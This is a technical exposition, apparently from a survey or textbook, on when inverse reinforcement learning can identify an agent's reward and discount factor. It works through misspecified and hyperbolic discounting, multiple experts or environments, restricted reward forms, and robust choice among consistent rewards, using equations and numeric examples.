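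Concavity encourages an agent to smooth its choices over time, but an impatient agent has little reason to do so. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that any twice-differentiable function h is the optimal policy of some such problem if γ is small enough, and showed how to construct the problem. Even chaotic paths, in which tiny differences in starting capital grow large, can therefore be optimal.

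Mitra and Sorger (1999), in *Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization*, characterise which policies and value functions can go together. The value function V is concave, so it lies on or below each of its tangents. Let D(x′,x) be the distance by which V at x′ lies below the tangent drawn at x:

D(x′,x) = V(x) + V′(x)(x′ − x) − V(x′)

The condition, apart from complications at the edges of the range, is

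γD(h(x′),h(x)) ≤ D(x′,x) for all x and x′

If we apply the policy to two states, the gap between V and its tangent can grow by a factor of at most 1/γ. Where V has a kink, any line that touches it from above can serve as the tangent.

The inequality follows from placing a plane on top of U at the observed choice (x, h(x)). Because h is optimal, the plane's slopes are V′(x) in x and −γV′(h(x)) in y. Since U is concave, it can't rise above this plane at any other observed choice (x′, h(x′)), where U equals V(x′) − γV(h(x′)). Rearranging gives the inequality. Conversely, if the inequality holds, the observer can take the lowest of these planes at each point as the reward, which is then concave and makes h optimal. Mitra and Sorger obtain a complete characterisation when more capital is never worse and the agent can throw capital away.

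A simple choice of V shows how much remains possible. If V is −x²/2, or −x²/2 plus a linear term, D(x′,x) is (x′ − x)²/2. Suppose the policy has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it never moves two states apart by a factor of more than L. The inequality then holds whenever

γ ≤ 1/L²

For a linear policy, this means that the state doesn't grow when multiplied by √γ at each step. The same rescaling turned a discounted linear-quadratic problem into an undiscounted one.

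For some policies this limit can't be raised. The tent map sends x to 2x on the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1 and to 2(1 − x) on the upper half, so L = 2 and any γ up to 1/4 works. To see why no higher γ does, write the inequality for x and x′ in both orders and add the two. The result is that γ times the fall in V′ between h(x) and h(x′), times the distance between them, can't exceed the fall in V′ between x and x′ times their distance. Each half of the interval has length 1/2, and the map stretches it over the whole interval. If V′ falls by F over the whole interval, each half gives

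γF ≤ (fall over that half)/2

The falls over the two halves add up to F, so 2γF ≤ F/2 and γ ≤ 1/4. The argument requires F to be positive and finite.

The logistic map 4x(1 − x) has the same stretching property, so by the same argument γ can't exceed 1/4. But the map's slope at zero is 4, so if V has finite, non-zero curvature there, D grows about 16-fold when the policy acts on a small x, and γ can't exceed 1/16. Since L is also 4, every γ up to 1/16 is possible.

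Someone who discounts by 5 per cent a year has a discount factor of 1/4 over about 27 years and 1/16 over about 54. Chaotic saving of this kind could therefore be optimal for them only if each step lasted decades.

Concavity gives an observer an upper limit on γ but no lower limit. If the inequality holds at one discount factor, it also holds at every smaller one with the same V, although the reward has to change. A policy with slopes no steeper than 1 doesn't restrict γ.

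### What a wrong discount factor costs

An observer who can't identify γ has to assume a value. If that value is wrong, the error may not show until something else changes, because in the original environment a reward fitted at the wrong γ reproduces the observed policy as long as the observer also plans with that γ.

The agent goes to state 2 with probability 0.8, and the observer knows that staying and going both earn zero but doesn't know z, the reward for each step in state 2. If γ is 0.5, z must be 3.0, and if γ is 0.9, z must be 1.76. If the reward for going then drops to −3, an agent with γ = 0.5 would go 38 per cent of the time. An observer who had assumed γ = 0.9 would predict 73 per cent, because the later rewards that offset the drop count for more in that model.

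Skalse and Abate examine how bad such errors can be when the form of the reward is unrestricted. In Theorem 54 of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer knows the agent's γ but wants to use the recovered reward at a different one. The theorem has two conditions:

- Potential shaping at the agent's γ doesn't change its behaviour. This is true of strictly optimal, entropy-regularised and Boltzmann-rational agents.
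- In at least one state, the choice of action affects the probabilities of the next state.

Under these conditions, some pair of rewards leads to the same behaviour at the agent's γ but has different optimal policies at the new γ. Therefore, no method can guarantee the right policy at the new γ, however much data it has.

The proof starts with a reward of zero and shapes it with a potential that is nonzero in only one state. At any discount factor other than the agent's own, this changes a policy's return by an amount that depends on how often the policy visits that state, by the earlier occupancy calculation. The second condition guarantees a state whose discounted visits the agent can influence, so some policies do better than others, whereas all were equally good under the zero reward.

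The guarantee fails no matter how close the two discount factors are. Suppose the agent in the two-state world gets a reward of 1 for staying, 0 for going and 2 in state 2. It then goes at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89. Shaping these rewards at γ = 0.9 with a potential of −80 in state 2 changes them to 1, −72 and 10. At γ = 0.9, going is still worth 8 more than staying. At γ = 0.89, going is worth 8.9 and staying is worth 9.1, so the agent stays.

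Such a small change in γ reverses the decision only because the shaped rewards are so large. For an entropy-regularised agent with rewards (1, 0, 2), if the observer knew that every reward lay between −10 and 10, no reward consistent with the policy when γ = 0.9 would favour staying when γ = 0.89. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all rewards, but a plausible limit on their size can restore a guarantee in a particular case.

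Skalse and Abate also measure the effect of a wrong discount factor, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Theorem 55 shows that, for any observed policy, the consistent set contains pairs of rewards whose distance at the new γ is arbitrarily close to 1. This is because a large enough potential outweighs the original reward, and reversing the potential's sign reverses the ranking.

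Skalse and Abate's results for an observer who assumes the wrong γ are similar. The inferred reward may have different optimal policies from the true one, whatever discount factor is used to compare them (Theorem 63). No bound below 0.5 on the distance between the two rewards is possible, even when the assumed γ is almost right (Theorem 74). These are also worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards, or requiring only a high probability of success, could give more favourable ones.

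### Agents whose preferences reverse

There may be no correct γ to find, because experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They fall steeply at first and then more slowly, so a person's preference between two later rewards can change as the rewards get closer.

In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate illustrate this with someone considering joining a gym. Buying a membership earns −1, exercising on the next step earns −16, and enjoying the benefits on the step after that earns 30. Going home earns 0 and ends the episode. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

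This person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees going home and never buys the membership. All three would behave alike under exponential discounting, the only kind under which preferences never reverse in this way.

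An observer who assumed exponential discounting would misread the naïve agent. If going home is worth zero in either place, an agent who buys a membership and goes straight home appears to enjoy buying memberships, even though the true reward for buying one is −1.

Skalse and Abate work out what the observer could recover with the right model. They consider only environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents, behaviour determines the reward up to a counterpart of potential shaping, which lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Unlike ordinary shaping, this counterpart has no simple formula, so the observer has to compute the new reward by working backwards from the end of the episode. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly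 how ambiguous the reward is for the resolute agent, because its policy can depend on time as well as state.

A reward recovered in this way still doesn't transfer to another kind of discounting. Theorem 9 covers cases where two discount functions give the next step different weights relative to the current one, and some choice affects the next non-terminal state. Every reward then has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy under the second discount function. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives the next step a weight of 1/2, so the theorem applies to planning with the recovered reward under exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. It doesn't apply with γ = 0.5, which gives the next step the same weight, but the two functions still differ two steps ahead, where the hyperbolic weight is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4. Theorem 8 shows that a difference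 at any step an episode can reach is enough to cause the problem in some environment.

Economists often use a simpler model of present bias, with weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor δ works like γ, and a β below 1 reduces the weight of everything after the current step. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; posted 2025) extends exclusion restrictions to this model, assuming a sophisticated agent. Without restrictions, every pair of β and δ again fits the data, with exactly one reward for each pair once the reference reward is set to zero. Two exclusion restrictions give two polynomial equations in β and δ, which usually have finitely many solutions.

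Finding β and δ separately is difficult in practice. The agent weighs the next period against today by the product βδ, so the separate values of β and δ matter only for later periods. For example, β = 0.7 with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.8 with δ = 0.83 both give the next period a weight of about 0.66, but the weights two periods ahead are 0.63 and 0.55. In simulations of a three-period model, Abbring and colleagues found that the same data gave precise estimates of the product but much less precise estimates of each factor.

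They suggest looking for evidence of preference reversals instead, such as a willingness to pay for restrictions on one's own future choices. In the gym example, a sophisticated person would pay up to 1 at the start for a contract that forced them to exercise. An exponential discounter would pay nothing, because they would carry out the plan anyway.

### When a shorter horizon helps

Surprisingly, given these results, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that deliberately assuming too small a γ often improves the outcome when demonstrations are scarce. They extended two standard methods, the linear programme of Ng and Russell and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so that cross-validation chose the discount factor along with the reward. They report that in tests on four tasks, a horizon shorter than the expert's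 often gave better policies in less computing time.

Their explanation is a trade-off. A longer assumed horizon makes it easier to overfit a small set of demonstrations, and a shorter one makes the final policy short-sighted. They prove a bound on the return that the learned policy loses compared with the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward and discount factor γ₀. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the assumed horizon and H₀ = 1/(1 − γ₀) the true one, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound can then be written as

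2H²c + H₀ − H

Here c shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs. It also depends on the number of states and the number of policies that could be optimal. For fixed c, the bound is smallest at H = 1/(4c), or at H₀ if H₀ is shorter.

The following values are for 25 states, four actions, γ₀ = 0.95 and a confidence level of 95 per cent, counting every deterministic policy as possible:

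| Demonstrated pairs | Assumed γ with the lowest bound | Bound at that γ | Bound at the true γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 19.1 | 113 |
| 100,000 | 0.94 | 11.2 | 11.3 |

The highest possible return in this problem is 20, so no policy can lose more than that. With 1,000 pairs, even the lowest value of the bound therefore guarantees almost nothing. With 100,000 pairs, the bound is lowest at nearly the true discount factor. The bound gives a reason why short horizons might help, but it is too loose to show how short the horizon should be.

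Part of the explanation is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues say the number of possible policies rises with γ, counting every policy that is optimal for some reward under which each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. The bonus reward meets this condition and makes any deterministic policy optimal at every γ, so by this definition the number never changes. The bound still gets worse at long horizons because of H², and the number might depend on γ if the reward had to come from a narrower class. The proof also shows only that some reward close to the true one fits the estimated policy, and an algorithm might choose a different reward that fits equally well.

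The experiments don't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the two papers define success differently. Xu and colleagues always pair the learned reward with the discount factor chosen for it, and evaluate the resulting policy in the environment where the expert acted. A reward and a γ can both be wrong and still produce a good policy there. If someone later combined that reward with the expert's true discount factor, Theorem 63 would apply and the policy could be much worse. The γ chosen by cross-validation also doesn't measure the expert's patience, since with few demonstrations it partly reflects the shortage of data.

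## Narrowing the set with a second policy or a restricted reward

The policy of one entropy-regularised agent does not determine the agent's value function, so one number per state remains unknown. A second policy can supply the missing equations if it comes from an agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment. An observer with only one policy can instead restrict the form of the reward, for example by assuming that it does not change with time over a finite horizon or that an action has the same reward in two states.

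### Two known discount factors

Take the two-state world again, with rewards x for staying in state 1, y for going and z for each step in state 2. For λ = 1, the policy of an agent with discount factor γ gives the observer one equation, which fixes the margin:

(1 − γ)y + γz − x = (1 − γ) log π(go) − log π(stay)

Suppose the rewards are (1, 0, 2). A patient agent with γ = 0.9 goes with probability 0.575, and an impatient agent with γ = 0.5 goes with probability 0.382. The right-hand side is 0.8 for the patient agent and 0 for the impatient one, so

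- 0.1y + 0.9z − x = 0.8
- 0.5y + 0.5z − x = 0

Subtracting gives 0.4(z − y) = 0.8, so z = y + 2 and x = y + 1. The observer has recovered the rewards, including their scale, up to an additive constant.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Let two agents share a reward and an entropy weight λ, and let the observer know both discount factors, γ and γ̃, and both sets of transition probabilities. The formula for the consistent set then expresses the same reward in two ways, once with the value function v and once with ṽ. Equating them gives

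λ log[π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)] = γE[v(s′)] − v(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] + ṽ(s)

where Ẽ averages over the next state in the other agent's environment. (The published equation has v in place of ṽ in that average, which is a misprint.) With n states and k actions, this is a system of nk linear equations in 2n unknown values.

Any two solutions of a linear system differ by a solution of the same system with zeros on the left. Here, that means a pair of functions w and w̃ with

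w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action.

Constant functions always satisfy this, with w̃ equal to w times (1 − γ)/(1 − γ̃). Cao and colleagues call the pair of decision problems "value-distinguishing" if at least one of w and w̃ is constant in every solution. In that case, by their Theorem 2, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. If w must be constant, the observer knows v up to a constant, and the formula gives the reward up to a constant. If w̃ must be constant, the same argument works with the other agent. There may also be no reward that fits both policies, which would show that the agents don't share a reward or that the observer has the wrong model of them.

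The two-state world passes this test for any two different discount factors. Staying requires (1 − γ)w₁ = (1 − γ̃)w̃₁, and remaining in state 2 requires the same of w₂ and w̃₂. Going requires w₁ − γw₂ = w̃₁ − γ̃w̃₂. Using the equations for staying and remaining to eliminate w̃ leaves

(γ − γ̃)(w₁ − w₂) = 0

so w₁ = w₂ unless the discount factors are equal.

### When a second discount factor adds nothing

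If the door to state 2 is jammed, an agent with rewards (1, 0, 2) stays 73 per cent of the time whatever its discount factor, because only the immediate rewards matter. The patient and impatient agents then have the same policy, which contains no information about z.

The same failure occurs in any environment where actions don't affect transitions. For any function w, there is then a w̃ that satisfies the equations above, so the equations don't force w to be constant.

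Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for two agents in the same environment. Let u = γw − γ̃w̃. The equations for w and w̃ then become

w(s) − w̃(s) = E[u(s′)]

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so u must have the same expected next value under every action. If only constant functions have this property in every state, then w − w̃ and γw − γ̃w̃ are both constant, so w must be constant when γ and γ̃ differ. If some non-constant u has the property, solving backwards gives a non-constant w. The condition doesn't involve the discount factors, so if one pair of different discount factors identifies the reward, every such pair does.

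The person who alternates between home and one of two offices fails this test. Let u be 1 at home and 0 at both offices. From any given place, the next value of u is the same whichever action the person takes. Observing a more patient person with the same tastes could separate the appeal of each office from the appeal of the journey to it, but would reveal nothing about the appeal of home. In the quadratic problem with two discount factors, the requirement that the control affect the average next state serves a similar purpose.

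### How accurate the answer is

Cao and colleagues tested their theorem on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a numerical optimiser the exact policy at γ = 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. Each run found a wrong reward that still reproduced the policy, with errors in the action probabilities of the order of 10⁻⁴.

They then added the policy at γ = 0.25. From the same six starting points, the optimiser consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with remaining errors of the order of 0.1, about a tenth of those with one policy. The fit to the policies was slightly worse, with errors of the order of 10⁻³, so a close fit to behaviour is a poor guide to the accuracy of the reward. Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining errors in the reward to the optimiser, which took only 2,000 steps. The equations are linear, so solving them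 directly would avoid this problem.

When the policies are estimated, the size of the error also depends on how far apart the discount factors are. In the two-state world, z − y is the difference between the two margins, divided by γ − γ̃. An error of 0.01 in one margin therefore changes z − y by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

For larger problems, the observer can inspect the singular values of the matrix of equations. Each singular value measures how strongly the policies respond when the unknown values change in a particular direction. The smallest is always zero, because adding matching constants to v and ṽ doesn't change the policies. Cao and colleagues recommend checking that the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest is not too large. In the two-state world, this ratio is 5.7 when the discount factors are 0.9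 and 0.5, and 256 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

Errors in the transition probabilities matter too. Rolland and colleagues show that if each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, measured by the largest singular value of the error, the true system identifies the reward as long as the second smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds

ε × √(2k) × the larger discount factor

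where k is the number of actions. (Their theorem refers to an eigenvalue, but the matrix generally isn't square.) In the two-state world, this guarantee allows an ε of up to about 0.17 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but only 0.004 with 0.9 and 0.89.

### Experts with different, unknown discount factors

An observer of two agents with different patience will rarely know their discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the motivating example of doctors, who differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. The paper studies experts who share a reward but have unknown discount factors. For any guess at those factors, it tests whether the resulting linear equations have a solution.

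They tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01 for three experts on each of three small tasks. A consistent reward existed only at the true discount factors. They then removed one expert from the simplest task, in which the agent chooses between three routes to a final reward. With two experts, every pair of different discount factors had exactly one consistent reward, up to a constant. To see whether this mattered, they used these rewards to plan in 100 versions of the task with new transition probabilities and discount factors. With about 40 per cent of the rewards, the resulting policies lost on average more than half of the return they could have earned.

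The two-state world shows why two experts are not enough. Their policies provide two equations, and for any two different discount factors, exactly one reward satisfies both. For example, the policies of the patient and impatient agents above also fit rewards of (1, 0, 3) with discount factors of 0.53 and 0.25.

Adding a third expert, or more, doesn't help in this world, because each one adds one equation and one unknown discount factor. Rewards of (1, 0, 3) therefore fit all of them. A search in steps of 0.01 could easily miss this, since the discount factors that go with the wrong reward will rarely be exact multiples of 0.01. The same doubt applies to the three-route task, which also has only one state where the agent's choice matters. Tasks with many real choices give more equations per expert, so the case for identification is stronger there.

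Yao and colleagues also developed two algorithms that estimate the reward and discount factors together, one for strictly optimal experts and one for entropy-regularised experts. Both ranked the experts' discount factors correctly but often got their values wrong. In the three-route task, the algorithm for entropy-regularised experts estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 when the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. Policies planned with the reward it estimated lost 21 per cent of the achievable return in new versions of that task, but at most 4 per cent in the other two tasks.

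### Changing the environment

A second environment can replace a second discount factor. Suppose the observer watches the agent with γ = 0.9 before and after the door jams. Before, the margin is 0.8. Afterwards, the agent stays 73 per cent of the time, so x − y = log(0.73/0.27) = 1, assuming that a failed attempt to go still earns a reward of y. Combining the two equations again gives x = y + 1 and z = y + 2. The observer can't learn anything about z from the jammed door alone, but can learn the agent's immediate preference, which couldn't be identified from the working door.

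Theorem 2 also covers this case, but Cao and colleagues state its condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland and colleagues restate it as a rank test. The observer writes the equations for w and w̃ as a matrix with one row for each state and action and 2n columns. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. In a 10 × 10 grid, two experts with γ = 0.9 passed the test when moves were random with probability 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other. Two experts with different discount factors also passed in the same grid.

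Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. A bonus for sunny days then changes no decision in any environment, so observing more experts can't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable whose next value depends only on its current one, and note that such variables are common in economics.

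Observed experts can be enough to predict the right policy in a new environment even if they don't determine a unique reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed experts gives the right policy in a new environment exactly when observing an expert there would not narrow the set of rewards further. In a grid with four wind directions, they needed four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, before adding more stopped narrowing the set. Rewards inferred from those four experts gave the right policy under new wind distributions, although the reward was not unique.

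### Designing experiments for a strictly optimal agent

A second policy is less informative when the agents are strictly optimal. If an agent in the two-state world goes at γ = 0.9 and stays at γ = 0.3, the observer learns only that x lies between 0.7y + 0.3z and 0.1y + 0.9z. The observer needs more environments to narrow this range further, and it helps if the observer can design them.

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely, for an agent whose reward depends only on the state. They distinguish the ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of the rewards, from the ambiguity that a better choice of environments would remove. Their procedure has two stages:

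1. The experimenter groups the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar knockout finds the worst.
2. In every other state, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. By changing α and halving the range of possible values each time, the experimenter finds the gamble that the agent considers as good as staying.

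If the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1, a state as good as the gamble has reward 1 − α. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the desired precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.001, about 24 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and ten for the gambles.

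Few experimenters have this much control. When only certain environments are available, Amin and Singh suggest repeatedly choosing the one that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of the consistent set and observing the agent there. They prove that this greedy method, given a logarithmic factor more experiments, comes within a small tolerance of the best guarantee any strategy can achieve with n experiments.

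Their test problem was a 10 × 10 maze in which the experimenter could add walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, a standard method had an average error of more than 5 in the worst-estimated cell, even with the best combination of maze and settings. That error is too large to distinguish the main reward from the minor ones.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

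An observer who can't get a second policy may be willing to assume that the reward doesn't depend on the action. The formula for the consistent set must then give the same reward for every action in a state. Comparing action a with a reference action a₀ gives

λ log[π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] = γ(E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,a₀])

By Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues, some state-only reward fits the policy exactly when some function v solves all these equations. If the agent in the two-state world goes with probability 0.8 at γ = 0.9, the only equation is 1.386 = 0.9(v₂ − v₁). This gives v₂ − v₁ = 1.54 and a reward that is 1.76 higher in state 2 than in state 1, so this one policy is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

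The assumption can also produce a wrong answer without warning. The agent with rewards (1, 0, 2) goes with probability 0.575. A state-only reward fits this perfectly, with state 2 worth 0.89 more than state 1 and no difference between staying and going. Under this reward, the agent would stay half the time if the door jammed, but it actually stays 73 per cent of the time. This risk is somewhat lower in larger problems. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 900 equations for 99 differences in value, so most policies fit no state-only reward and the observer can reject the assumption. Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could then take the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

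If a state-only reward exists, it is unique up to a constant when constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected value at the next state is the same under every action. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition for identifying an unrestricted reward from two discount factors in one environment.

For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues restate the condition in terms of links between states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. A state-only reward is identifiable exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. On the chessboard-like grid where the agent has to move at every step, no chain connects squares of different colours. If the agent can also stay put on just one square, it can reach both colours from there in one step, so a chain connects them.

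This corrects a 2018 theorem by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, which did not clearly state what the actions must be able to do. In a random environment with only one action, a state may lead to every other state, so all states are linked, but the agent has no choices for an observer to learn from. Cao and colleagues also require each state to have as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

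### Rewards built from a few features

Observers can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Unrestricted rewards are not identifiable in this model because productivity is outside the firm's control. With 400 states, the rank of the system for two experts was 552 instead of the required 799. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment, the weights became exactly identifiable. Not even an additive constant was left undetermined, because no weighted sum of the three features is constant.

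When the features are unknown, the observer can look for a reward that needs as few of them as possible. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to rewards that change over a finite horizon, as an alternative to assuming that they change only a few times. It puts the reward at each time step in a column of a matrix, whose rank is the smallest number of features that can be combined to produce every column. Finding the consistent reward with the lowest rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead, a standard substitute that makes the problem convex.

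In one experiment, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid valued its home and a source of water by amounts that drifted over time. The method recovered both features from the policy. The authors then used the reward to predict behaviour in grids with new barriers or with "sticky" cells that were hard to leave. The table gives the log-likelihood that each predicted policy assigned to the agent's real behaviour, and values closer to zero are better:

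| Policy used for prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copy of the original policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for a reward with randomly drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward did almost as well as the true one. A constant reward did worse than copying the old policy in both grids, even though the method that estimated it was given the true features, so a wrong restriction can do more harm than good. The low-rank method had an advantage because the true reward had two features. In general, the simplest consistent reward may not be the true one. For example, if the policy hardly changed over time, its logarithm would be a consistent reward with almost a single feature.

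### Choosing when several rewards remain

Often the observer has to act before the data identify a single reward. The usual approach is to pick any reward consistent with the data and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action or estimate whose worst-case loss across all consistent rewards is smallest. This also bounds the observer's loss, which shows whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

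To estimate a single number, such as the difference in return between two policies, the observer can find the lowest and highest values that any consistent reward allows and report the midpoint. The error is then at most half the range.

Suppose an observer knows that the margin in the two-state world is 0.8 at γ = 0.9 and that all the rewards lie between 0 and 2. The immediate preference for going, y − x, can then be anything from −1 to 2. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.5, which is off by at most 1.5. An arbitrarily chosen consistent reward could be off by 3. Without limits on the rewards, the range would be infinite and the method would give no useful estimate.

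Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which Alice values three kinds of object along a road. An observer uses one demonstration and five comparisons to estimate how much more she would value a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The differences consistent with this data range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the observer can't be sure which policy Alice prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference is 0.39.

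When the observer has to report a whole reward function, the robust choice may not be consistent with the data. If only two rewards remained, reporting their average would halve the largest possible error, but the average might not explain the observed behaviour. The robust choice is always consistent with the data if the consistent set is convex and the observer measures error by straight-line distance.
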